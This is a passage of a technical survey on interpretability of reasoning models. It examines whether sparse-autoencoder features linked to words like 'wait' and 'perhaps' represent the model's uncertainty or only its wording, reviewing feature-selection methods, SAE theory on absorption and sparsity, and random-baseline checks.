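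These figures appear to be the share of doubt phrases that contain each word, not the share of each word's uses that express doubt. Suppose a set of traces contains 100 expressions of doubt and 1,000 uses of "wait". If 73 of the doubts include one "wait" each, only 7.3% of the uses of "wait" express doubt. Such heavy use is realistic, since "wait" appears an average of 77 times per response in LIMO, a dataset of reasoning traces for fine-tuning.

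Kim and colleagues also state their claim formally, writing $s_{t-1}$ for the text so far, $Y$ for the answer and $Z_t$ for the model's internal assessment of its reasoning. They say that $I(Y; Z_t \mid s_{t-1})$ can be positive, meaning that the assessment contains information about the answer that the text does not, but that this information stays inside the model.

With fixed weights, however, the text determines every internal state. If $Z_t$ is one of those states, it can't hold information beyond the text, so the quantity is zero. Internal states still affect the output, because the model computes the next token through them, and attention can carry them to later positions.

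The weaker claim that writing doubt down lets more layers respond to it is more plausible. Attention in a given layer can only read what lower layers wrote at earlier positions. An assessment formed in layer 19 of a 32-layer model can therefore reach layers 20 to 32 at later tokens, but not layers 1 to 19. If the model writes "wait", the word enters at the first layer, and every layer can respond to it.

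The experiments fit this weaker version. When Kim and colleagues blocked the nine words, performance fell by around 10%, and the models sometimes wrote "hold on" instead. They also fine-tuned models on 800 correct solutions that the models themselves had written when instructed not to express doubt. The 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 then solved 43.3% of the problems on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics exam, down from 80.0%. Written doubt seems useful, although the fine-tuning may also have taught the model to check its work less. Testing the stronger claim requires changing the internal assessment while keeping the text fixed, which neither experiment did. Experiments that alter internal confidence directly do find changes in behavior.

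Their proof that occasional expressions of doubt lead the model to the correct answer doesn't settle the question either. It assumes that each expression of doubt reduces the entropy of $Y$ by at least a fixed amount whenever much entropy remains, which is most of what needs proving. Even if the entropy reaches zero, the model may be certain of a wrong answer.

### Difficulty, length and style

Kim and colleagues found that the nine words appeared more often on harder benchmarks and in smaller models. On AIME 2024, a distilled R1 with 1.5 billion parameters wrote "wait" 75% more often than the 14-billion-parameter version, and "perhaps" 235% more often. They take this as a sign that the words reflect uncertainty. But a model could also learn from its training data that solutions to hard-looking problems contain hedging words, and use those words on such problems whether or not it is uncertain.

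Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem removes much of the effect of difficulty. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) does this with a regression that adjusts for the problem, the model and the length of the trace. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, wrong attempts had 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones (p = 0.0007). On Cortes, another problem set, the estimated difference was 0.82, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p = 0.33).

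Hedge counts can predict wrong answers through trace length, because longer traces have room for more hedges and wrong answers often follow longer traces. Althoubi counted hedges in Qwen3-8B's responses to MATH-500 and found that the count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807. Althoubi then subtracted the number of hedges expected from length alone. For example, if traces average one hedge per 100 tokens, a 2,000-token trace with 26 hedges would score 6. With this adjustment, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the count by length instead gave 0.611.

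Althoubi concludes that hedge counts actually measure length. That is a good reason to distrust raw counts, but a model may write more because it is unsure, so adjusting for length can also remove some of the signal. Other results suggest that hedging carries some information beyond length. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that words such as "alternatively" and "however" are denser in reasoning models' wrong responses, even after adjusting for length. A test of a feature should compare traces of similar length from the same model, because models differ in typical length, as *U-Space* (2026) observes.

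Models also differ in how much they hedge at the same level of confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, fine-tuning lowered the average decisiveness of the model's steps from 0.80 to 0.46. Yet its confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89 when estimated from hidden states, and from 0.74 to 0.79 when estimated from token probabilities. The model had picked up R1's hesitant style without becoming less sure. The model that contains feature 61104 was trained in a similar way.

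Training data can influence which hedges a model uses. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on LIMO, in which "perhaps" is rare. On problems that were hard for them, these models mainly used "wait" more often, while the distilled R1 models had also used "perhaps" much more often. A feature for "perhaps" could therefore look like a good indicator of uncertainty in one model and a poor one in another only because their training texts differed.

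### From words to features

Suppose a feature's activation has a correlation of $a$ with hedging, and hedging has a correlation of $b$ with the model's uncertainty. The correlation between the feature and the uncertainty can then lie anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, the correlation between the feature and uncertainty can be anywhere from −0.43 to 0.75, so the feature could track uncertainty well, not at all, or in reverse. Gani and colleagues found values close to this $b$ for individual steps with two of their three estimates. If $a$ and $b$ were both 0.95, the correlation would have to be at least 0.8, and evidence about words would be nearly enough to show that the feature tracks uncertainty. Researchers have measured much weaker links than that between words and uncertainty.

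The formula gives a baseline. If a feature responds only to hedging, and adds no information about uncertainty beyond the words, its expected correlation with uncertainty is $ab$, or 0.16 in this example. A measured correlation of 0.16 is therefore no evidence that the feature represents anything more than the words. A much higher value would suggest it does, although the extra information could be about difficulty or length. A more direct test would be to compare the feature's activation on the same word when the model is sure and when it is unsure.

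## Finding candidate features

An SAE can contain tens of thousands of features, so researchers shortlist candidates before testing them. The selection method limits what they can find. For example, searching for features that are active near hedging words will find ones that respond to those words, but may miss a feature that tracks the model's uncertainty in passages without them.

### Starting from a word list

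Galichin and colleagues found feature 61104 with a method that starts from a list of words. To build the list, they compared R1's solutions to problems from OpenThoughts-114K, a public dataset, with the reference solutions. They ranked words by how much more often R1 used them, cut the ranking where the differences leveled off, and removed words that are also very common in books. They then chose ten of the remaining words by hand, guided by linguistic research on how people talk while exploring ideas and by their own reading of traces.

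*Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models* (Khamadeev and Galichin, 2025) gives "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as examples of such words. Not all of these are hedges, because "however" can introduce a firm objection and "alternatively" can introduce a second method that the model is just as sure of.

The resulting measure, ReasonScore, compares a feature's activity near the ten words with its activity elsewhere. In "Hmm, maybe I dropped a sign", the window of two tokens before "maybe" and three after it runs from "Hmm" to "a", so a feature that is active only on "dropped" gets credit too. Let $s_i^{near}$ be feature $i$'s average activation inside these windows, divided by the sum of that average over all features, and let $s_i^{far}$ be the same share for all other tokens. Then

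$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = s_i^{near}\,H_i^{\alpha} - s_i^{far}$$

Here $H_i$ is the normalized entropy of the feature's activity across the ten words. It is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it is active around only one. The exponent $\alpha$, which Galichin and colleagues set to 0.7, controls how heavily the score penalizes narrow features.

Suppose three of the ten words are hedges. One imaginary feature is equally active around those three and inactive around the other seven, while another is equally active around all ten:

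| Imaginary feature | Share near listed words | Share elsewhere | $H$ | $H^{0.7}$ | ReasonScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hedges only | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.59% |
| All ten words | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1 | 1 | 0.70% |

The feature for hedges has the larger share near the listed words but the lower score. The penalty is meant to exclude features that detect a single word, but it also favors features for a general thinking-aloud style over features specific to doubt. A feature for the model's own uncertainty could score even lower. If the model were unsure just as often in passages without any of the ten words, the feature's share would be the same near those words as elsewhere, and its score couldn't be above zero because $H^{0.7}$ is never more than 1.

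Galichin and colleagues computed the score on 10 million tokens of OpenThoughts and kept the top 0.3% of the SAE's 65,536 features, leaving 200 candidates. After reading examples, they accepted 46 and sorted them into three kinds: uncertainty (such as 61104), exploration (25953) and reflection (4395 and 46691). They set aside the other 154 because the activation patterns were too ambiguous to classify with confidence. This is sensible for finding features with clear labels, but it could exclude a feature that tracked the model's uncertainty across many wordings, since such a feature might look ambiguous to someone who sees only the text.

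Selecting candidates this way weakens some of the later evidence about them. Suppose ten candidates were all selected because they are active near words like "maybe", but only one represents the model's uncertainty and the other nine respond only to wording. All ten will probably have such words in their top examples, so finding "maybe" there leaves each candidate's probability of representing uncertainty at one in ten. The same finding would be informative for a feature picked at random from the whole SAE, since most features have nothing to do with hedging. The vocabulary, the scores and the examples that Galichin and colleagues read also all came from OpenThoughts, so the examples weren't independent of the texts used for selection.

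Reading the examples was still useful, since it led to 154 rejections. It can show that a feature responds to tentative passages in general and not to an accidental property of the windows. Evidence that the feature represents more than the passages themselves has to come from something the score didn't use, such as answer entropy.

### Comparing reasoning text with ordinary text

Contrastive selection compares feature activations on two sets of text, so it doesn't need a word list. Ma and colleagues, following several earlier papers, ran reasoning traces and ordinary text through a model and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's *d* between the two sets and kept the top 100. Because only the highest activation counts, a trace that repeats "wait" forty times is treated the same as one that contains it once, but a longer trace is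 more likely to contain it at all.

A feature that only detects the word "wait" can score very well under this procedure. Suppose its activation is 5 on "wait" and 0 on everything else, and "wait" appears in 90% of the traces and 2% of the ordinary texts. Its maximum activation per text then averages 4.5 in the traces and 0.1 in the ordinary texts, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.7. That makes *d* about 3.8, a very large effect. A feature that tracked uncertainty could score much lower, because a model may be unsure at some point in almost any text, which would make the maxima high in both sets.

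Contrastive selection can find features nobody thought to look for, but it picks up every difference between the two sets, including vocabulary, layout and subject matter. Ma and colleagues therefore treated their candidates as hypotheses, and many of these candidates turned out to activate when a few associated tokens appeared in ordinary text.

Some of the unwanted differences disappear if both sets come from the same model. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in a mode where it reasons at length with the same model in a mode where it doesn't. In the thinking mode, a few features were strongly active regardless of how complex the problem was. They are unlikely to represent uncertainty, which should vary with difficulty, although the overall pattern could hide a single feature that does vary. Suppressing the most active features also disrupted the LaTeX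 and the boxes around final answers, so these features affect formatting, whatever role they play in reasoning.

For a hedging feature, the two sets should differ in how sure the model is. Patel and colleagues draw this kind of contrast by comparing questions with high and low answer entropy, though they study multiple-choice answers rather than reasoning traces.

### Looking just before "wait"

A different approach is to examine the model before it has written the hedging word. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, did this with a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that reads two models at once. Theirs read the residual streams of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, after layer 15. Its encoder adds up contributions from both:

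$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{B}a^{B} + W_{enc}^{R}a^{R} + b\big)$$

$B$ stands for the base model and $R$ for the reasoning model. Each of the 32,768 features has one activation but two decoder directions, one for rebuilding each model's vector. If a feature's direction is long in the reasoning model and close to zero in the base model, the feature belongs mainly to the reasoning model. If both are long, the two models share it.

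To find the features that matter for "wait", Troitskii and colleagues used a procedure they call latent attribution:

1. They cut off each trace right before its first "wait".
2. They added up the probabilities that the reasoning model gives to all spellings of "wait" as the next token. Call the total $M$.
3. For each feature, they estimated how much $M$ would fall if the feature's activation at the last token were zero.
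4. They averaged these estimates over 620 traces and kept the 50 features that raised $M$ the most and the 50 that lowered it the most.

Doing step 3 exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature and every trace. The estimate replaces those runs with a linear approximation:

$$\hat{m}_j = f_j\,\big(v_j \cdot \nabla_a M\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ measures how fast $M$ changes with the residual stream, and $v_j$ is the feature's direction in the reasoning model. If the activation is 2 and their dot product is 0.03, zeroing the feature should lower the probability of "wait" by about 6 percentage points. The approximation is least reliable where the probability is already close to 0 or 1, because the gradient is nearly zero there. Features that together make "wait" almost certain can therefore each get a score near zero.

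Most of the features that raised the probability of "wait" activated most strongly on the words "wait" and "But". The features that lowered it were more varied. One activated most strongly on the full stop at the end of a line of reasoning and another on final answers, while others activated where the model started over or expressed uncertainty. None of the 50 promoting features belonged only to the base model. More suppressing than promoting features belonged only to the reasoning model, though Troitskii and colleagues warn that this classification is imperfect.

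They then steered with all 100 features on one problem, which asks for three primes that add up to 100. Amplifying the promoting features often produced strings like "WaitWait", and steering against them made "wait" disappear. Their best guess is that the promoting features simply contribute to producing the word. Steering with some of the other features made the model go back to its initial approach, wrap up, or recall irrelevant facts. With one feature, it kept repeating "I don't know" even though it had already found the solution 2, 19 and 79.

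They tested four features further on 100 problems from MATH-500, amplifying each for the first 100 tokens. The model had solved 81 of the problems without steering. It solved between 79 and 84 with three of the features, and 61 with the fourth, the only one from the promoting group. All four lengthened the median solution, by 21% to 45%, despite their supposedly different functions. A random direction would have been a useful comparison. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that adding random noise to the same model's activations also made it write "wait" more often.

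Examining activations before a "wait" rules out the possibility that a feature is active because the model has just read that "wait". The feature could still be a word predictor, and choosing features by their effect on the probability of "wait" tends to find word predictors. The "WaitWait" outputs suggest that many of the promoting features are of this kind. The suppressing features are more interesting candidates, partly because a search for features that promote hedging words would have missed them.

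Ward and colleagues averaged the model's layer 10 activations at positions 8 to 13 tokens before it abandoned a line of reasoning, usually at the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted an average that included other positions. Steering with the resulting direction made the model backtrack, and the version they computed from the base model's activations did not directly promote "wait" or "but". The direction therefore probably isn't a simple word predictor, but it is unclear what it represents. It was present in many contexts, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. They also measured the effect of steering by counting "wait" and "hmm" in the output, so their evaluation still relied on specific words.

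*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) traces which features led a model to predict the word "Wait". It uses adapters, which are sparse networks that reproduce how fine-tuning changed a model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time. In the example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had correctly concluded that two number bases add up to 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait". The largest contributions to that prediction came from features that promote hesitation words. Those features depended on information from the base model and on other features active on the prompt's formatting. The answer "70" contributed almost nothing. Hu and colleagues found no adapter features that checked the answer or expressed uncertainty, and they describe the hesitation as reflexive.

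That is a serious problem for the assumption that the state before "wait" must contain doubt. But the adapters cover only what fine-tuning changed in the MLPs, and Hu and colleagues say the base model's MLPs may already do some form of verification or uncertainty management. A hesitation feature could be getting its input from those MLPs.

### Features of whole sentences

A hedging word takes up one or two tokens, while a doubt about a step can span a sentence or more. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* argues that token-level SAEs are too fine-grained to capture changes in the direction of reasoning. Several groups have therefore trained SAEs on one vector per step.

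Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, call their version RISE. They split traces into steps at a delimiter token and recorded the residual stream at each delimiter, by which point the model has processed the whole step. They trained an SAE with only 2,048 features on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's traces for 500 math problems, without using a word list.

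Zhang and colleagues again relied on words to choose which features to study. GPT-5 labeled each step as reflection, backtracking or other, and they looked for the features most active on each kind. The prompt defined a reflection step as one checking earlier reasoning and "stating its own uncertainty". A simple keyword search for phrases such as "wait", "make sure" and "hold on" agreed with the language models' labels on more than 85% of steps. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the labels are reliable. It also means that a keyword search would have selected much the same steps, although some of the agreement may come from steps that every method labeled "other".

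Steering at the end of each step with the average of the directions specific to reflection changed the number of reflection steps on AIME 2025 problems. The number fell from 90.5 to 58.6 with the strongest suppression and rose to 166.9 with the strongest amplification. The averaged direction therefore affects how often the model writes steps that sound like checking.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also came closer to selecting features for uncertainty itself. They gave each decoder direction a weight, added the weighted sum to the recorded states, and adjusted the weights to minimize the entropy of the next-token distribution. They called the highest-weighted directions confidence vectors. Steering with them reduced reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, with one fewer correct answer out of 30. "Wait" became less common at the start of steps,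 and numbers more common.

This is the only method in this group that selects features by a measured quantity instead of by words or labels, but that quantity is the model's uncertainty about its next token, not its answer. At the start of a step, "Wait" and "Alternatively" are plausible alternatives to ordinary continuations, so making them less likely lowers the entropy even if the model remains just as unsure of its answer. The SAE was also trained on the last layer, where very little computation remains before the logits, so a direction can lower entropy just by strongly promoting one token. The optimization finds directions that make the model's output more certain when added, but it doesn't check whether they are more active when the model is already confident, as a feature that represents confidence should be.

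Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used far smaller dictionaries in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They averaged the activations over each of 430,122 sentences and trained SAEs with between 5 and 50 features, so that each feature had to represent a broad kind of reasoning step. A language model then read 200 of each feature's sentences and named the feature. Between 10 and 20 categories were enough to describe the traces reasonably well. Averaging reduces the influence of a single "maybe", which is one token among perhaps twenty. But with so few features, an SAE is likely to put being unsure, sounding unsure and checking a result into the same category, so a small dictionary is better for finding passages to study than for distinguishing between hypotheses about them.

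### When the features appear in training

Galichin and colleagues also asked whether their 46 features exist before a model learns to reason. They trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations on ordinary web text, then continued training the SAE in stages, switching to the reasoning model, to reasoning traces, or to both. They counted one of the 46 features as present at a stage if that stage's SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's.

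| What the SAE was trained on | Top 200 by ReasonScore | The 46 accepted features |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 6% | 0% |
| Then reasoning model, ordinary text | 9% | 0% |
| Then base model, reasoning traces | 17% | 4% |
| Reasoning traces first, then both | 78% | 60% |
| Reasoning model first, then both | 73% | 51% |

They conclude that the features emerge only after reasoning fine-tuning. The 0% in the top row is weak support for this, because an SAE's features depend on its training text as well as on the model. The row below also shows 0%, even though that SAE was trained on the reasoning model, where the 46 features were found. Its training text contained few reasoning traces, so there was little pressure to learn features for them. The base model's SAE could have missed existing features for the same reason.

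A fairer comparison keeps the text fixed. On reasoning traces, the figure is 4% for the base model, or about two features, and 60% or 51% once the reasoning model is included. This large difference probably reflects a real change in the model, but the comparison isn't quite clean because the SAEs in the last two rows had two rounds of further training and the base model's SAE had only one. Training the base model's SAE for a second round on the same traces would have shown how much that matters.

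The threshold makes the result look more absolute than it is, because a feature with a best match of 0.69 counts as absent. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.016, and the best match among 65,536 random directions would only be about 0.07. A match of 0.5 would be far above chance, so "0% present" could mean that the 46 features have no counterparts or that their counterparts are recognizable but rotated. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may miss features that fine-tuning has rotated. The bottom rows give an idea of how often the method misses features, since it failed to find 40% to 49% of them even with the right model and the right kind of text.

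Ward and colleagues studied the same pair of models and found a backtracking direction in each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which would only just pass the 0.7 test. Steering with either one caused backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model. Fine-tuning seems to have repurposed a direction that already existed in the base model for backtracking.

Venhoff and colleagues argue more broadly that base models already have most of the mechanisms. They steered Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for different kinds of reasoning step and used the distilled R1 model to determine when to apply each one. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 37.8% to 63.4%, closing 56% of the gap to the reasoning model's 83.4%. Since they optimized the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's own sentences, some of the gain may come from what the vectors add rather than from what the base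 model already had. Even so, the result suggests that at least some relevant mechanisms existed before fine-tuning.

Even if the 46 features are entirely new, they could reflect writing style rather than uncertainty. Fine-tuning on R1's traces teaches a model when to write "wait" and "maybe", which requires internal states that predict those words. Features that do this would appear at the stage where Galichin and colleagues found theirs. The Llama model that Gani and colleagues studied came to sound less decisive without becoming less confident, which shows that this style can change independently of confidence. A base model can already be more or less sure of an answer, so there is no obvious reason why a feature for uncertainty would appear only after reasoning training.

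A researcher could separate these explanations by fine-tuning two copies of the base model, one on traces with the hedging words deleted and the other on traces with those words moved to randomly chosen steps. If a feature like 61104 emerged only in the copy trained on misplaced hedges, it would have come from the hedging words.

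## Why sparse autoencoders favour recurring words

A search can only find features that the SAE has learned, and SAEs may learn words more readily than the states they express, such as doubt. The word "wait" adds much the same vector to the residual stream each time it appears. The model's doubt might concern a minus sign in one trace and the meaning of the question in another, so its activations might differ each time. The SAE could then represent the word with one feature but would need many for the doubt, and the sparsity penalty discourages using many.

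### A fixed cue and a varying state

Ma and colleagues turn this idea into a small mathematical model, in which an activation during reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and $a$ is its fixed size. The random vector $g$ represents everything about the reasoning that varies between traces. It is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, which are orthogonal to $v_1$ and to one another. Its average energy, or squared length, is 1, so the varying part $b\,g$ has an average energy of $b^2$. This mathematical model describes reasoning in general, but for hedging words we can take $g$ to be the reasoning model's uncertainty.

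The SAE in this model has an ideal dictionary $W$, with one feature for the cue and one for each of the other directions. It chooses the activations $z$ that minimize

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Because the directions are at right angles, each feature's optimal activation depends only on the component of $h$ along its own direction. Suppose that component has size $x$. Raising the activation slightly above zero reduces the squared error at a rate of $2x$ and increases the penalty at a rate of $\lambda$. The optimal activation is therefore $x - \lambda/2$ if $x$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, and zero otherwise. This rule is called soft-thresholding.

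The cue loses $\lambda/2$ only once. The varying part can lose that much in every one of its directions, and its components are small to begin with, each having a standard deviation of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. Ma and colleagues' theorem limits how much of its energy the SAE recovers on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; b^2\,\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

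Here $u$ is the threshold in standard deviations of one component, and $\phi$ is the standard normal density. Few values of a normal distribution lie far from its center, so the bound falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

With $a = 1$, $b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and 100 directions for the varying part, the cue and the varying part start with equal energy. The threshold is 0.2, so the cue keeps 0.8 of its size, or 64% of its energy. The varying components have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the threshold is two standard deviations from zero. On average, fewer than five of the 100 components exceed it, and those also shrink by 0.2. By the theorem, at most 5.4% of the varying part's energy survives, and the exact formula in the proof gives about 1.2%.

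The result depends heavily on the number of directions:

| Directions in the varying part | $u$ | Bound on recovered energy | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Over 100%, so no limit | 72% |
| 4 | 0.4 | Over 100%, so no limit | 50% |
| 25 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for Top-K SAEs, which have no penalty but keep only the $K$ largest components, at full size. In the example, the cue is ten times the standard deviation of the other components, so it is almost certain to be kept. The recovered share of the varying part's energy is at most

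$$\frac{K}{k-1}\,\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$$

For a fixed $K$, this share approaches zero as the number of directions grows, but only slowly. With 100 directions, each unit of $K$ adds 12.6 percentage points, so the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative once $K$ reaches 8. Even if the variation filled all 4,095 directions that remain in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream after the cue, the bound at $K = 128$ would be 63%. Those 128 features must also represent everything else in the vector, but the case against Top-K SAEs is still much weaker.

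### Where the argument could fail

The most important assumption for uncertainty is that $g$ averages to zero. Anything common to all states of doubt would show up in the average, so the model assumes that only the cue recurs. If being unsure moved the activations in the same direction every time, that direction would act as a second cue. If it had size 1, the SAE would shrink it to 0.8, as it does with the word. Some evidence suggests that confidence lies close to a single direction. If so, the theorem gives no reason to think an SAE would miss it. The SAE would still lose mild doubts, because it would set any component below 0.2 to zero.

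The variation could also span many directions but lie mostly in a few. If four directions held half the energy and the other 96 shared the rest, the SAE in the example would recover about 18.5% instead of 1.2%.

Real dictionaries also have many more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. This could help the SAE, since it could have one feature for doubts about arithmetic and another for doubts about what a question means. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that SAE features can divide up a many-dimensional structure, each covering one region. If an SAE split doubt this way, a researcher looking for a single uncertainty feature would find several narrow ones.

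Ma and colleagues present the theorem only as motivation for their experiments on wording, and it shouldn't be treated as more than that. It describes a failure that could happen under assumptions that may not hold for uncertainty.

### Evidence from trained SAEs

Some trained SAEs behave as the theorem would suggest. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs, which read one token at a time, with SAEs that read the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Averaging over 64 tokens shrinks a vector of length 1 that a word adds at one token to length 1/64, while a state that lasts for the whole chunk keeps its full size.

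All the SAEs were trained on the same text and the same model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with the same dictionary size. Some features responded to a consistent concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. These made up 17.2% of 1,000 features sampled from a standard token-level SAE and 34.8% of 1,000 sampled from the chunk-level SAE that reconstructs its own input.

A test on backtracking used one feature from each SAE and passages rewritten to remove words like "wait" while keeping the change of plan. The chunk-level feature detected 66% of the rewritten passages, and the features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. On the original passages, though, a token-level SAE had the best overall detection rate across the five kinds of reasoning tested.

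Those token-level features clearly depended on the words. But Wang and colleagues had selected them before removing the cues, so the same SAEs could contain other features that would have passed the test. Sparsity alone can't explain the difference, since all the SAEs had the same limit on active features. The amount of text an SAE processes at once also matters. Backtracking described in a passage is different from uncertainty in the model processing it.

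How often a feature is active also affects whether an SAE learns it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active thousands of times more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth, a Top-K SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequently active. This suggests that an SAE is more likely to learn a feature for "wait" than for a rare kind of doubt, although the artificial directions were active independently of one another, unlike words and states in a real model.

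### Absorption and "feature hedging"

Even if an SAE learns a feature for uncertainty, that feature may be inactive in places where the model is unsure. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports this problem in features for the first letters of words. One feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero impaired the model's ability to name the first letter, but had little effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction.

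Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) favour recurring words because the sparsity penalty increases with total activation. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are represented by perpendicular vectors of length 1. If each has its own feature, the activations add up to 2. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two vectors gives the same reconstruction with an activation of about 1.41. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use this combined feature whenever the word appears and leave the general "starts with S" feature off.

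Something similar could happen with hedging. If a model is nearly always unsure when it writes "perhaps", a "perhaps" feature could absorb the direction for uncertainty, and the general uncertainty feature would be inactive on that word. A search for features active near hedging words could therefore miss the general feature. The "perhaps" feature would appear to detect only the word, but suppressing it would also remove information about the model's uncertainty.

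Absorption doesn't require the word and the state to coincide perfectly. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that it also occurs when features co-occur imperfectly, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues still describe it as widespread in large SAEs and propose a training method that makes the choice of features more consistent across inputs.

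An SAE with too few features can merge correlated concepts, a separate problem called "feature hedging" that is unrelated to hedging language. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues show that a feature can also include a negative amount of another concept. For example, if a model mostly writes "clearly" when it is sure, and the SAE has no feature for uncertainty, the SAE's "clearly" feature could include a negative amount of uncertainty.

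| | Absorption | "Feature hedging" |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error, with too few features |
| Worse in | Wider SAEs | Narrower SAEs |
| Possible effect on a "perhaps" feature | Active only on "perhaps", but its direction includes uncertainty | Responds to both the word and uncertainty, and its direction includes both |
| Possible effect on an uncertainty feature | Inactive on "perhaps" | The SAE has no such feature |

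Changing the size of the SAE therefore reduces one problem but worsens the other. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, reduce absorption but merge more features. Chanin and colleagues got better results on several measures by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in training, but neither problem went away.

### Comparison with random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested how strongly a clearly labelled feature indicates that an SAE has avoided these problems. They trained three kinds of SAE in which some parts stayed random. In the first, the feature directions were random and never changed. In the second, the directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. In the third, the encoder weights, which determine what activates each feature, stayed random.

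The table gives average scores over three training runs on Gemma-2-2B. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
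| Directions near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but they use the best baseline for each measure. The baseline that matches trained SAEs on causal editing trails them on concept detection by more than the closest baseline does, and that closest baseline is far behind on causal editing. Across three sets of activations from two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

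The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature of the model can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline could therefore have learned a good deal about the model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

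One language model wrote a description of each feature from its top examples, and a second used the description to predict which passages would activate the feature. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the one with directions near their random starting points. Another SAE kept its random encoder weights, and training adjusted only its features' directions and how strong an input each feature needed to become active. About 30% of its features still scored above 70%, where guessing would give 50%. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, that would be about 22,000 with a fairly accurate description, and a search for hedging words could easily turn up a few of them.

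## Testing whether wording alone activates the feature

A feature with a convincing description may still respond only to particular words. Researchers can check this by inserting those words into unrelated text. If the feature activates there, the words alone are enough to activate it. Ma and colleagues applied this test, called token injection, to the 100 top-ranked candidates from each of their comparisons between reasoning traces and ordinary text. They then had a language model look for counterexamples to the features that passed. Both tests were designed for reasoning in general and need some changes to work for uncertainty.

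### Inserting a feature's top words

To find a candidate's top words, Ma and colleagues averaged its activation over all occurrences of each token in the reasoning traces and ranked the averages. They ignored tokens that occurred fewer than five times. They ranked pairs and triples of neighboring tokens in the same way.

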